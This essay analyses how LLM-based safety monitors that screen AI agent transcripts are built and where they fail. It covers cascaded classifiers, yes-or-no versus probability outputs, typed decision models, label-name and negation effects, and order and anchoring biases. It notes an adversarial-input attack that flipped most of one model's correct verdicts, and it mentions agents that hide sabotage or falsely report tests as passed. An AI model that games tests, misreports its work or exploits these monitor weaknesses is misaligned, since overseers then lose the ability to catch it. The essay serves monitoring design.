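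For the invented agents, this would mean asking "sabotage?" again about every transcript labeled "ordinary mistake". The extra question would be asked about 50,000 transcripts instead of a million, and a perfect judge would recover all 60 hidden cases. This adds so few questions that it seems worth considering for both sides, though someone has to know beforehand which wrong label sabotage tends to get.

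### Decision trees run by language models

A study of children's speech comes close to the critics' proposal. Clinicians use the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change (BOSCC) to track how autistic children's communication changes during treatment. A trained coder watches a short recording and follows a decision tree to a score from 0 to 5. In *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026) had small open language models do this coding from transcripts of 326 six-minute segments. They asked each question in a separate prompt, without the answers to earlier questions, took the majority answer from five runs, and then combined the answers by following the tree.

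A score counted as correct only if every answer on the true path was right. For the item on back-and-forth conversation, which has six questions and seven endpoints, the best models reached a balanced accuracy of 33.6%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each outcome, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. For the item on echoed or stereotyped speech, the best result was 26.3%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

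Separate prompts didn't make the path accurate, because the errors came from the individual questions, as results for one of the stronger models show. The first conversation question had a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. The second sends 281 segments down one branch and 22 down the other, and it scored 50.5%, about what a model would get by always choosing the common branch. The third applies only to those 22 segments and asks whether the child answered at least two linked questions on one topic. The model answered "no" 21 times and missed every true "yes" case. In one of them, a child who was asked which door to open answered "number one", and the examiner then asked where number one was. The model didn't treat the two questions as part of the same exchange.

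Much of the trouble came from the task. Speech recognition software produced the transcripts and turned "A cookie!" into "I'm cookie", which the model then treated as an odd way of referring to oneself. Prescott and colleagues didn't test the same questions together in one prompt, so we can't tell from their results whether asking them separately helped. But the results show that separate questions make errors easier to find, because each question has its own score.

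SemTree gives a reason for caution about the question tree itself. Gao and colleagues used 8,276 test cases in which the system reads a written rule and a person's situation, then decides whether the answer to the person's question is yes, no, irrelevant, or dependent on more information. A program builds the tree from the judge's own answers on practice cases, at each point choosing the question that most reduces uncertainty about the final decision. The judge can answer each question with "yes", "no" or "unknown".

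| How the same judge reached its decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direct question with four possible answers | 68.23% |
| Tree built for another judge | 47.87% |
| Tree rebuilt from this judge's answers | 64.39% |
| Rebuilt tree after a round of new questions | 67.70% |

The borrowed tree lost 20 points because the two judges answered the same questions very differently. On one question, over the same 5,243 cases, the first judge answered "yes" 199 times and never "unknown", while the second answered "yes" 2,156 times and "unknown" 1,244 times. A company that replaces the model in its pipeline but keeps the old sequence of questions takes the same risk, even if the new model is better.

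But the rebuilt tree did about as well as the direct question while asking only three questions per case, so the result is evidence against a badly fitted gate, not against gates in general. The new questions corrected 975 decisions but also made 701 correct decisions wrong.

Gao and colleagues gave each of the six clauses in a Chinese advertising policy its own small tree, as the critics recommend, so that one listing can receive several labels. But they added a gate within one clause, which bans promises that a product makes people taller but exempts claims about children's growth. When the judge answered one question about the whole clause, it caught all 18 violations among 65 listings and wrongly flagged 24 others. When it answered one question about the claim and then another about the exemption, it wrongly flagged only 5 but missed 3 violations. One was a "height-growth artifact" made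 of seaweed calcium. The judge recognized the claim but gave a probability of 0.51 that the exemption applied, although the listing mentioned no child. The sample is small, but a safety classifier that exempts fiction or authorized security testing has the same kind of gate.

### What asking everything costs

Supporters of staged screening reply that separate questions multiply both the bill and the false alarms. Suppose the company puts ten questions to every transcript, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and flags any transcript that gets at least one "yes". If the errors are independent, the share of harmless transcripts flagged is

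1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

In the original million transcripts, that is about 95,600 false alarms, compared with about 10,000 for a single question. At a recall of 90%, the company would find 90 harmful transcripts, fewer than one in every 1,000 flagged. To hold the combined rate at 1%, each question would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The combined rate would be lower if the questions' errors overlapped, and if all ten wrongly flagged the same transcripts, it would be only 1%.

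Research on topic trees also supports the critics less than its warnings about unrecoverable errors suggest. In *Hierarchical Classification of Web Content*, Dumais and Chen sorted web pages into 13 broad and 150 narrow categories. A flat method, which ran all 150 narrow classifiers on every page and ignored the broad categories, had an F1 of 0.476. A hard gate, which tried a narrow category only if its parent had a probability of at least 20%, had an F1 of 0.497 with about a sixth of the comparisons. They also ran every classifier and multiplied the broad and narrow probabilities, so that a low broad score did not rule out a narrow category. This had an F1 of 0.495, no better than the hard gate. In *On the Selection of Negative Examples for Hierarchical Text Categorization*, Fagni and Sebastiani likewise describe top-down methods as at least as accurate as flat ones, and far faster.

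This is good evidence for a lenient gate, but not for how well one handles rare harms. Dumais and Chen's F1 weights each category by its number of test pages, so the gate could reject every page in a rare category and barely change the overall score. Their tree also had only two levels, and they warned that errors might cascade more in deeper trees. F1 would have been 0.711 with a perfect top level, so errors in the first decision still lowered it a lot.

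Asking ten questions separately need not take ten times the compute either. Pérez and colleagues trained one model with nine outputs, one for each of the eight characteristics and one for calls to action, and it computes all nine in a single pass. Nine separate models would have needed about a billion parameters instead of 100 million. Linear probes save compute in a similar way, since ten probes can share activations that the guarded model has already computed.

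The company could also give each of the ten questions its own cascade. One cheap model answers all ten at once, with the recall and false positive rate of the original stage one, and each "yes" triggers one call to the costly classifier about that question alone. With the invented costs and independent errors, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Cost per transcript | Recall | False alarms |
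|---|---|---|---|
| Original cascade, one broad question | 2 | 85.5% | about 500 |
| Ten questions, costly classifier on everything | 200 | 90% | about 95,600 |
| Ten questions, each with its own cascade | 11 | 85.5% | about 5,000 |

The third design asks every question about every transcript, so finding an ordinary mistake doesn't stop it from checking for sabotage. It costs more than five times as much as the original cascade and raises ten times as many false alarms, and if the cheap model misses a harm, that question still isn't checked again. Whether it is worth the money depends on how often one broad question misses harms that ten narrow ones would catch. The table assumes that both do equally well.

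## Forced yes-or-no answers against scores and "uncertain"

The ten-question designs just compared use forced choice, which means the classifier must pick one of the listed answers, here "yes" or "no", and cannot abstain. Other designs let it abstain with an answer such as "uncertain", or give a score, usually a probability of harm.

The case for forced choice is mostly practical. Whoever writes a yes-or-no question has to decide beforehand what counts as harm. Two people who read the same transcript can usually agree on "Did the agent report a test as passed without running it?", whereas for "How honest was the agent, from 0 to 10?" each has to invent a scale. The company can easily check the judge's agreement with people by having both label the same few hundred transcripts and counting the matches. A program can also act on a "no" at once, while an "uncertain" has to go to a reviewer or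 a more expensive model.

Written scores from language models have also done badly in tests. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compares 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts, using ten ratings of each response, generated with different random seeds. The ratings changed with the seed and clustered near the top of the scale, so better and worse responses often tied. These ratings were for general quality rather than harm, but a safety judge that writes out a score such as "7" may be just as inconsistent. A program can avoid this randomness by reading the probability the model assigns to each possible answer before it writes one.

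### Ten transcripts with a probability of 0.3

Suppose a classifier gives ten transcripts a harm probability of 0.3 each, and its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 30% of all transcripts with this score are harmful. About three of the ten should be harmful, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the classifier answers "no" for all ten. Each "no" is the best single guess, but if the cases are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A plainly harmless transcript with a score of 0.001 also gets a "no", and if the pipeline keeps only the label, later stages can't distinguish it from a transcript that scored 0.3.

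If stage two performs as it did in the original invented cascade (90% recall, 1% false positives, 20 units per transcript), the company's options for the ten transcripts are:

| Rule | Harmful transcripts caught | False alarms | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 0.5 or above | 0 of 3 | 0 | none |
| Flag at 0.25 or above | 3 of 3 | 7 | none |
| Answer "uncertain" from 0.2 to 0.8 and escalate | 2.7 of 3 | 0.07 | 200 units |

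The last row is probably too kind to escalation, since borderline transcripts are likely to be harder than average for the second stage too.

The right cutoff depends on how bad each error is. If a missed harm costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging a transcript with probability p is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives

cutoff = F / (F + M).

A cutoff of 0.5 therefore treats both errors as equally bad. Flagging the ten transcripts makes sense once a miss is more than 2.33 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the cutoff falls to about 0.001.

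With calibrated scores, recovering the borderline cases would add little to the roughly two million units the cascade already uses. The invented million transcripts include only 100 harmful ones, so at most 333 could have a calibrated score of 0.3, and escalating them all would take 6,660 units. But if only 1% of the transcripts with that score were harmful, a cutoff of 0.25 would flag 99 harmless transcripts at that score for every harmful one. The case for scores therefore depends heavily on whether close to 30% of the transcripts that a real classifier scores at 0.3 are harmful.

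### When both answers are reasonable

A judge can also be unsure because the question is ambiguous, which more evidence from the transcript won't resolve. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies "rating indeterminacy", where a rater may find more than one rating correct for an item. It compares forced choice with "response sets", in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

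Suppose ten people judge whether a message is threatening, and three answer "yes" and seven "no". The seven may all think "no" is the only reasonable answer. Or they may all think both answers are reasonable and pick "no" by default, in which case all ten accept "yes" as reasonable. The forced answers are the same in both cases. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove that forced choices cannot in general reveal raters' response sets (the answers each rater finds reasonable), even if the raters never make mistakes. The remedy is to list an option for every combination of reasonable answers, for instance by adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers fit.

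The argument that forced choice makes agreement easy to check is weaker because people and judges may resolve doubtful cases differently. If people answer "yes" when in doubt and a judge answers "no", they will seem to disagree even when they read every message the same way. A worse judge that also answers "yes" when in doubt can then look better. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

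Old labels can hide the same ambiguity. Guerdan and colleagues could recover only three answers from the published ratings in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity: "very toxic", "toxic", and a combined "not toxic or hard to say". Treating the last group as harmless counts every "hard to say" rating as a "no".

In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues also found that forced choices underestimate how common a property such as toxicity is. This is partly true by definition, because a rater who makes no mistakes picks "yes" only if "yes" is reasonable, so the share who pick it can't exceed the share who find it reasonable. Someone who thinks that doubtful cases shouldn't count as toxic would prefer the lower number. Supporters of forced choice could also simply instruct raters to answer "yes" whenever "yes" is reasonable. That would include the doubtful cases without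 a third option, but a reviewer could no longer tell them from the clear ones.

### Typed decision models

On 15 September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of written answers. It was the first of what its users call typed decision models. The caller sends a text and one or more questions, each with a list of permitted options. Each option has a short name and usually a written definition. Jev returns a probability for each option, and the probabilities for a question add up to 1. For a question about an agent's transcript, the options might be "sabotage", "ordinary mistake" and "benign", with probabilities of 0.08, 0.31 and 0.61.

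The model can only return options on the list, which makes the output easy for a program to use. However, an unlisted harm must still go under one of the listed options. If an agent leaked a customer's data, the model in this example would have to assign all of the probability to sabotage, ordinary mistake or benign. It can choose "uncertain" only if the caller has included it.

*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release, and its findings give some support to critics of early stopping. Jev's interface handles many questions about one text in a single pass and answers each without using the answers to the others. In one test, asking for 17 labels at once instead of one raised Jev's median response time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds. Jev's price of $0.042 per million input tokens also weakens the objection that asking every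 question costs too much.

The accuracy results are less impressive. Only five of the 27 papers that evaluate a model clearly include the obvious comparison with option probabilities read from an ordinary language model, and Tang and Zheng conclude that the typed interface has shown no accuracy advantage of its own. In judging which of two responses is better, Jev scored 1.3 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an easier test and 14.6 points below it on a harder one, at 0.36% of the fee. A cascade that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6 scored 92.5 at 57% of GPT-6's fee, while GPT-6 alone scored 93.1. However, the confidence thresholds did not carry over to every stronger model tested as the second stage.

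Jev's calibration matters more for rare harms, and it varies with the task. On records of car crashes, its probabilities implied that the features were present 4.8% of the time, while human readers found them 2.7% of the time. On tests of detecting alignment failures (cases where an AI system acts against its instructions or its users' interests), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.047 when all the tests were pooled. The gap was 0.168 on the median single test, because Jev's average probability did not match how common failures were in each test. Good calibration on a pooled set is therefore only weak evidence of good calibration on any particular stream of traffic.

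Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, and the lowest value observed in 2.4 million answers was 0.01. If it gave that score to every harmless transcript in the hypothetical million, the scores would add up to about 10,000 harmful transcripts, a hundred times too many. The cutoff of 0.001 from the earlier calculation would flag every transcript. A company could still use Jev to rank transcripts, but it couldn't rank the many tied at 0.01 against each other.

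An attacker can also make the scores misleading. Tang and Zheng report a test that added input text optimized to mislead Jev without changing the right answer. Of the decisions Jev had originally got right, 61.4% became wrong, and 45% ended with a probability of at least 0.7 on a wrong option. A pipeline that escalates only scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would have accepted nearly all of that 45%.

All this evidence comes from a few days of work on essentially one version of one commercial model and a handful of open imitations, so the numbers may soon be out of date.

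### Names that override definitions

Companies put their policy in an option's written definition, but two studies found that typed decision models often give the definition less weight than the option's name. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 1,200 yes-or-no questions from four kinds of office decision. One kind asks whether a person should look at an AI agent's run. Normally the name "no" goes with the definition "No human attention is warranted" and "yes" goes with "A human should inspect this run". They then swapped the two definitions and changed nothing else. A model that follows the definitions should choose the same definition as before and return the other name. The table shows how often the models chose a different definition after the swap. Laya and Open-Jev are open models built on Jev's pattern.

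| Option names | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| false / true | 49.7% | 47.8% | 31.9% |
| rejected / accepted | 45.8% | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

(Open-Jev's column includes 600 more questions with more generic definitions.) Jev changed at most 1.3% of its decisions when Sun and colleagues ran the same requests twice, so random variation explains little of its 32.5%. Random strings such as "xg6a6" did about as well as 0 and 1 on Jev, which suggests that the meaning of "yes" and "no" causes the problem. The swap even reversed Laya's ranking of cases, which moving the cutoff cannot fix. The chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scored higher than a randomly chosen "no" case fell from 93.8% before the swap to 23.2% after it.

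The swap is more a diagnostic than a picture of normal use, since nobody would deliberately attach the definition of "yes" to the name "no". Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, come closer to ordinary conditions. They worked only with open models and deleted every definition on 833 items from three public language tests. One Laya model's accuracy barely changed, going from 84.9% to 85.6%. The same model could use the definitions, since it reached 79.7% from them alone when the options were renamed A and B, but it made little use of them when the options also had meaningful names.

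That is harmless when the name and the policy agree. Azizi and colleagues tested what happens when the name doesn't contain the policy. They generated support tickets with a routing rule that appears only in the definition, for example that a ticket qualifies if the customer is on a certain plan and wants a refund. The Laya model was right 74.2% of the time when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were named A and B.

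The cause was one line of code in Laya's software, which writes each option into the model's input as the name followed by the definition. VON, another open model, receives only the definition, and changing the names had no effect on it. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from Laya's input, the effect disappeared. When they added names to VON's input that contradicted the definitions, its accuracy on the public tests fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. Because the models' weights stayed the same throughout, this is unusually clear evidence that the names in the input caused the effect.

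Ordinary language models have the same weakness when a program reads option probabilities from them. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 78.9% on the tickets with the meaningful names and 90.9% when A and B replaced them. When it wrote out its answer instead, it scored 93.0% with the meaningful names and 95.1% with A and B. Reading a probability takes less computation and gives a score, but it was less accurate here.

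Neither study tested a category called "benign", so we can only infer how a model would apply it. Suppose a company defines "benign" as "the agent completed every required check and reported every failure". An agent that skips a test and politely announces success doesn't meet that definition, but its transcript looks benign in the everyday sense. A model that follows the category's name instead of its definition would label the transcript benign.

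The evidence on "other" suggests the opposite. In their first version of the ticket test, Azizi and colleagues defined one option as "none of the above applies". The models tended to prefer whichever option had the more specific definition, and this preference mostly disappeared when the definition spelled out the opposite of the rule instead. A vague catch-all might therefore attract too few transcripts rather than too many, setting aside any general tendency to answer "no". Either way, a harmless category needs a definition as concrete as those of the harmful categories.

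Both groups recommend neutral names when the definitions contain the rule, but neutral names can lower accuracy. On the public tests, where the ordinary names were informative, renaming the options A and B lowered the Laya model's accuracy by five points. Sun and colleagues found that replacing names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8% on 683 questions with three to sixteen options. A long list of harm categories looks more like those questions than like a yes-or-no choice, so I don't expect renaming to be a safe default there.

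A company can test its own model by asking the same question under two sets of names.

Names that conflict with their definitions also undermine escalation. With ordinary names, the Laya model's confidence indicated fairly well which of its answers were right. When names and definitions conflicted, its most confident answers were the most likely to be wrong, so a pipeline that escalates low-confidence cases would send on many correct answers and keep the errors. Azizi and colleagues suggest escalating the cases where two sets of names give different answers. On the tickets, this flagged 19% of cases, about 90% of which were errors. Accuracy was 74.2% on all cases and 89.2% on those not flagged.

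A model can also get a yes-or-no question wrong simply because the question is negated. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of a question, the Laya model's probabilities barely changed, so its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.8%. VON, which ignores names, failed in the same way. A model asked "Is it false that the request is authorized?" would tend to give the wrong answer with its usual confidence.

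### Probabilities that are nearly always 0 or 1

Cutoffs and uncertain bands are useful only if some scores fall in the middle. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found a model whose scores rarely did. The audit borrows a regularity from human surveys. Take two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and let

q = P(answers differ when A comes first) − P(answers differ when B comes first).

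Quantum models of how people answer questions predict that q = 0, which is called the QQ equality. Under this equality, question order can change the answers, as long as a person's two answers differ equally often in both orders. In a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest, 22.1% of respondents gave different answers for the two men in one order and 22.5% did in the other, even though the share who called each man honest moved by up to eight points.

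Kang put 18 pairs of questions to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, entering each possible first answer into the conversation in turn and recording the model's probabilities for the second. The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, but the probabilities were too extreme for these failures to reveal much about how the model reaches its answers. Kang calls a pair saturated if more than half of its measured probabilities put over 99% on one answer. Seventeen of the 18 pairs were saturated when the model answered directly, as were 7 of 8 when the prompt told it to answer as a survey respondent. When one answer has a probability over 99%, cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.5 give the same label, so the probability adds little to the answer.

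A score near 0 or 1 is fine if the answer is clear, but the model's near-certainty came partly from the answer format. In 13 of the pairs, the letters A and B stood for the answers, and swapping the letters sometimes reversed a nearly certain choice. For four of those 13, the swap changed whether the equality held.

The result comes from one small model and mostly from opinion-survey questions, so it doesn't show that safety judges are saturated. The security model that Mayoral-Vilches tested gave about a third of requests a score between 0.3 and 0.7. A company can check whether its own judge is saturated by plotting the judge's scores before choosing a cutoff. If nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1, lowering the cutoff will catch almost nothing more.

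### Letting the judge answer "uncertain"

Adding "uncertain" to the list of answers avoids the need for a meaningful probability, but models may use the option too much. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three language models 1,000 logic problems, each with a definite true-or-false answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points, from about 79% to 59%. On multiple-choice questions with four ordinary options, adding it had little effect. The drop on true-or-false questions is a problem for safety screening, where many questions are yes-or-no.

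Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" worked almost as well. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked again about the problems the models had declined, the models got about 66% right. They conclude that a spare option triggers much of the abstention.

For a pipeline, though, the result is better than the drop in accuracy suggests, because Ling and colleagues count every "Unknown" as an error, whereas a pipeline would escalate it. When the models could answer "Unknown", about 91% of the answers they did give were correct, compared with 79% when they had to answer every problem. Wrong final answers fell from about 21% of all problems to 6%. The models also did worse than average on the problems they had declined, so their abstentions were somewhat informative about difficulty.

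Allowing "uncertain" answers increases the number of escalations. If a judge answered "uncertain" on 34.5% of the hypothetical million transcripts, the second stage would receive 345,000 of them instead of about 50,000, and the cost would rise from 2 units per transcript to 7.9. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than logic problems, so the real rate could be much lower.

Judges can also abstain too rarely. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), language models and physicians graded answers to medical questions and could abstain. The two models whose grades came closest to the physicians' never abstained. They may have had little reason to, but any mistakes they made appeared as definite grades, with nothing to prompt a physician to check them. The number of abstentions alone doesn't show whether the option works. A company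 also has to know how many of the cases the judge would otherwise get wrong are ones where it abstains.

Another approach lets the program decide when to abstain. The system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) measures how spread out the judge's probabilities are and looks up outside evidence when the spread is too high. If the judge is still too uncertain after reading the evidence, the system abstains. The lookup usually helped, but on 14% to 29% of items, depending on the set of factual questions, it made the judge less certain, sometimes because the sources conflicted. A company can adjust this threshold to control how many transcripts it escalates, which it can't do with an "uncertain" option in the prompt. But the method works only if the judge's probabilities have some spread to measure, and those from Kang's small model would have had very little.

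## Do earlier answers and option order change the verdict?

Question order affects how people answer, as a Gallup poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore showed, and it also affects how people label harmful content. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which annotators answered two questions about each tweet, one on hate speech and one on offensive language. They called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

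The gap was much smaller in Kern and colleagues' own experiment, which had 917 annotators and 3,000 tweets. Annotators who saw the hate speech question first for each tweet answered "yes" 29.6% of the time, compared with 28.2% for those who saw it second. Another group, who answered both questions on one screen, said "yes" least often, at 26.8%. Nobody knows the true share, so the higher figures aren't necessarily more accurate. The order also affected classifiers trained on the labels. Those trained on the hate-speech-first labels had a balanced accuracy of 70.4% on hate speech, compared with 68.1% for the other order. A first-stage classifier trained on human labels can therefore pick up an order effect even if it answers only one question.

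Order can affect language models more directly, because each answer in a conversation becomes part of the input for the next.

### A history of yes and no answers

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested this with 12 language models and 84,088 calls. (The name stands for "accumulated message effect on LLM judgments".) The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared once on its own and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers about other items. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Temkit ran each combination ten times and calculated

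score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer alone).

The target answer is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two histories. The average score was −0.054, a shift of about five percentage points, and 10 of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect.

Under the formula, a negative score after a mostly-"no" history means the model said "no" less often than it did without any history. Temkit describes this shift as a pull toward "no", which is the opposite.

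| Earlier answers | Target | Average score | Implied change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "no" | −0.113 | up 11.3 points |
| Evenly split | "no" | −0.101 | up 10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | up 5.3 points |

On this reading, every kind of history made "yes" more likely, by about nine points on average. The headline figure is smaller because scores with different targets partly cancel each other out. Two other results in the paper fit this interpretation. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave "yes" a higher probability after both kinds of lopsided history. The same model rejected five borderline comments, including "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?", ten times out of ten when they were presented alone. After ten answers that were mostly "no", it accepted all five every time.

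So the models weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. Judging other items at all seems to have mattered more than what the verdicts were. On the code questions, 50 evenly split judgments lowered Nano's rate of "no" answers by 30 points, while 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, lowered it by only 5. In the main experiment "yes" always meant approval, so the shift toward "yes" made the models more lenient. We can't tell from this which way a judge would move on safety questions, where "yes" usually means harm.

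The effect, in standardized terms, was slightly more than twice as strong on items where the model's answers varied a lot without a history. It didn't grow as the number of earlier answers rose from 5 to 50, and Temkit didn't test fewer than five. Temkit reports that five mostly-"no" answers had the same effect wherever they appeared among 45 evenly split ones. That result is weak evidence about whether position matters, because evenly split answers alone had produced a shift of about the same size.

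Content moderation is the closest of the three areas to safety classification, but the evidence there is weaker. The average score was −0.031, and the confidence interval for the effect touches zero. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, though, and the majority verdict changed in about 11% of the content moderation comparisons, some presumably by chance. Across the whole dataset, about 7% of responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", and the overall effect nearly disappears under the least favorable assumption about those responses.

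Stronger models moved less. The average score was −0.120 for GPT-4.1 Nano, but only about −0.04 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Even a small shift could matter in a long sequence of questions. If a shared conversation lowered recall on each question from 95% to 90%, a path of five questions would keep 59% of harmful transcripts instead of 77%. But Temkit's histories are about other items, whereas a safety judge often answers several questions about the same transcript, so an earlier answer may be legitimate evidence for a later one. For example, a judge that has established that a user is suicidal should read the chatbot's next reply differently.

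### Good items first, bad items last

Temkit wrote the histories in the main experiment, but a second experiment used the models' own answers. Three small models each judged all 21 items from one area in a single conversation, starting with seven clearly good items, followed by seven ambiguous ones and seven clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% where the clearly bad items began. Temkit presents this as self-reinforcing drift.

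A judge with no bias would produce almost the same curve, since it should accept the good items at the start and reject the bad ones at the end. Temkit acknowledges in an appendix that the design can't separate bias from correct judgment. The comparison with verdicts on the same items judged individually gives little sign of a problem, since the average score was −0.015, too small to distinguish from zero. However, errors early in the list could have cancelled opposite errors late in the list.

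Temkit also tried interleaving, or alternating items that should get a "yes" with items that should get a "no". The upward curve disappeared, as it would for any competent judge. But the average score was −0.116, so the interleaved verdicts were further from the verdicts on single items than the sorted ones were. Temkit still recommends interleaving when a company has to judge many items in one conversation, though the experiment gives no good reason to prefer it. A more informative test would run the same list forward and backward and compare the two verdicts on each item.

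### Showing stage two the first verdict

A later stage's prompt can also include an earlier verdict. Psychologists call the pull of an earlier number or label on a later judgment anchoring. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, with 192,000 attempted evaluations, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the text and the scoring guide. Another added a note describing the text as a revision and giving an attempt number and an earlier score, which was chosen at random.

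Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt contained the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's average changed by only 0.03 points, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no detectable change.

Every earlier score was below 4, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise later judgments. It also doesn't show whether the models reacted to the number or to being told that the text had already failed once. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on single texts. On a piece of creative writing, the model gave the top score a probability of 93% without the note and almost zero with it, and an earlier score of 3.9 had nearly the same effect as one of 1.0. But on a summary, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the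 old one.

The same team then ran a test much closer to a safety pipeline. A company that checks marketing messages had 441 that humans had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 classified the messages again, with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

| Messages | Correct with no earlier label | Correct with a wrong label shown |
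|---|---|---|
| 222 that the old classifier got wrong | 48 (21.6%) | 25 (11.3%) |
| 219 that the old classifier got right | 167 (76.3%) | 150 (68.5%) |

In the first group, the prompt showed the old classifier's mistake, and GPT-4.1 made 48% fewer corrections. In the second group, Kapetanovic and colleagues added a wrong label themselves. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had labeled correctly without help, 17 (10.18%) switched to that wrong label. None of the messages in the second group was compliant, so some of the wrong labels would have cleared a message that a person had objected to.

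These figures are a worst case, because every label shown was wrong. A real second stage would also receive correct labels, which might improve its verdicts. The prompt added an attempt number along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole effect.

In the invented cascade, stage two reads only flagged transcripts, so the label "stage one: harmful" would be the same for every transcript and couldn't help stage two tell them apart. It could still bias stage two toward a harmful verdict. Stage two correctly clears about 49,495 harmless transcripts. If the label turned 10.18% of those into false alarms, false alarms would rise from about 500 to about 5,500, and precision would fall from 15% to under 2%.

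The label would cause a different problem if the company rechecked transcripts that had exited early. Without the label, stage two would find 4.5 of the five harmful ones on average. If "stage one: harmless" cut stage two's corrections by 48%, it would find about 2.3. Both calculations use rates from one model and one company's messages, so they only illustrate the direction and possible size of the problem.

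The stage-one score varies between transcripts, so it might be worth using. Anthropic's production cascade combines both stages' scores afterward, so the second classifier doesn't need to take the first one's score as input.

### The order of options and criteria

A judge that has given no earlier answers can still be influenced by the order of the options in its prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a scoring guide that listed and described the scores 1 to 5. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in each position. A judge without position bias should then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31% of the time and the score listed first 12% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b instead favored the first position, choosing it 28% of the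 time. The larger gpt-oss-120b chose the first and last positions between 19% and 21% of the time on all four collections of texts. Larger models aren't always less biased, however, since Gemma 3 27B was more biased than the 12B version.

Xu and colleagues also had the judges score several criteria in one prompt, four for summaries and six for stories, and changed the order of the criteria. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a safety judge that answers several questions about one transcript. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's scores in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, and the largest was 0.8. gpt-oss-120b, whose scores had barely changed with the order of options, had average gaps of 0.25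 and 0.30, similar to the other judges. So a company that finds no option-order effect in its judge still has to test the order of its questions.

Changing the option order also changes newer commercial models' answers, though often not by much more than they vary from run to run. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment of 200 movie-review sentences from 1 ("very negative") to 5 ("very positive"). Reversing the numbering changed between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) of the labels.

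When the output included some randomness, as it usually does in deployed systems, running the same prompt twice changed 5% of GPT-5.4's labels, and reversing the numbering changed 10%. For four of the ten models, Wang and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect of reversal from this random variation. Other layout changes had a larger effect on some models. Moving the worked examples relative to the sentence changed 61.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels.

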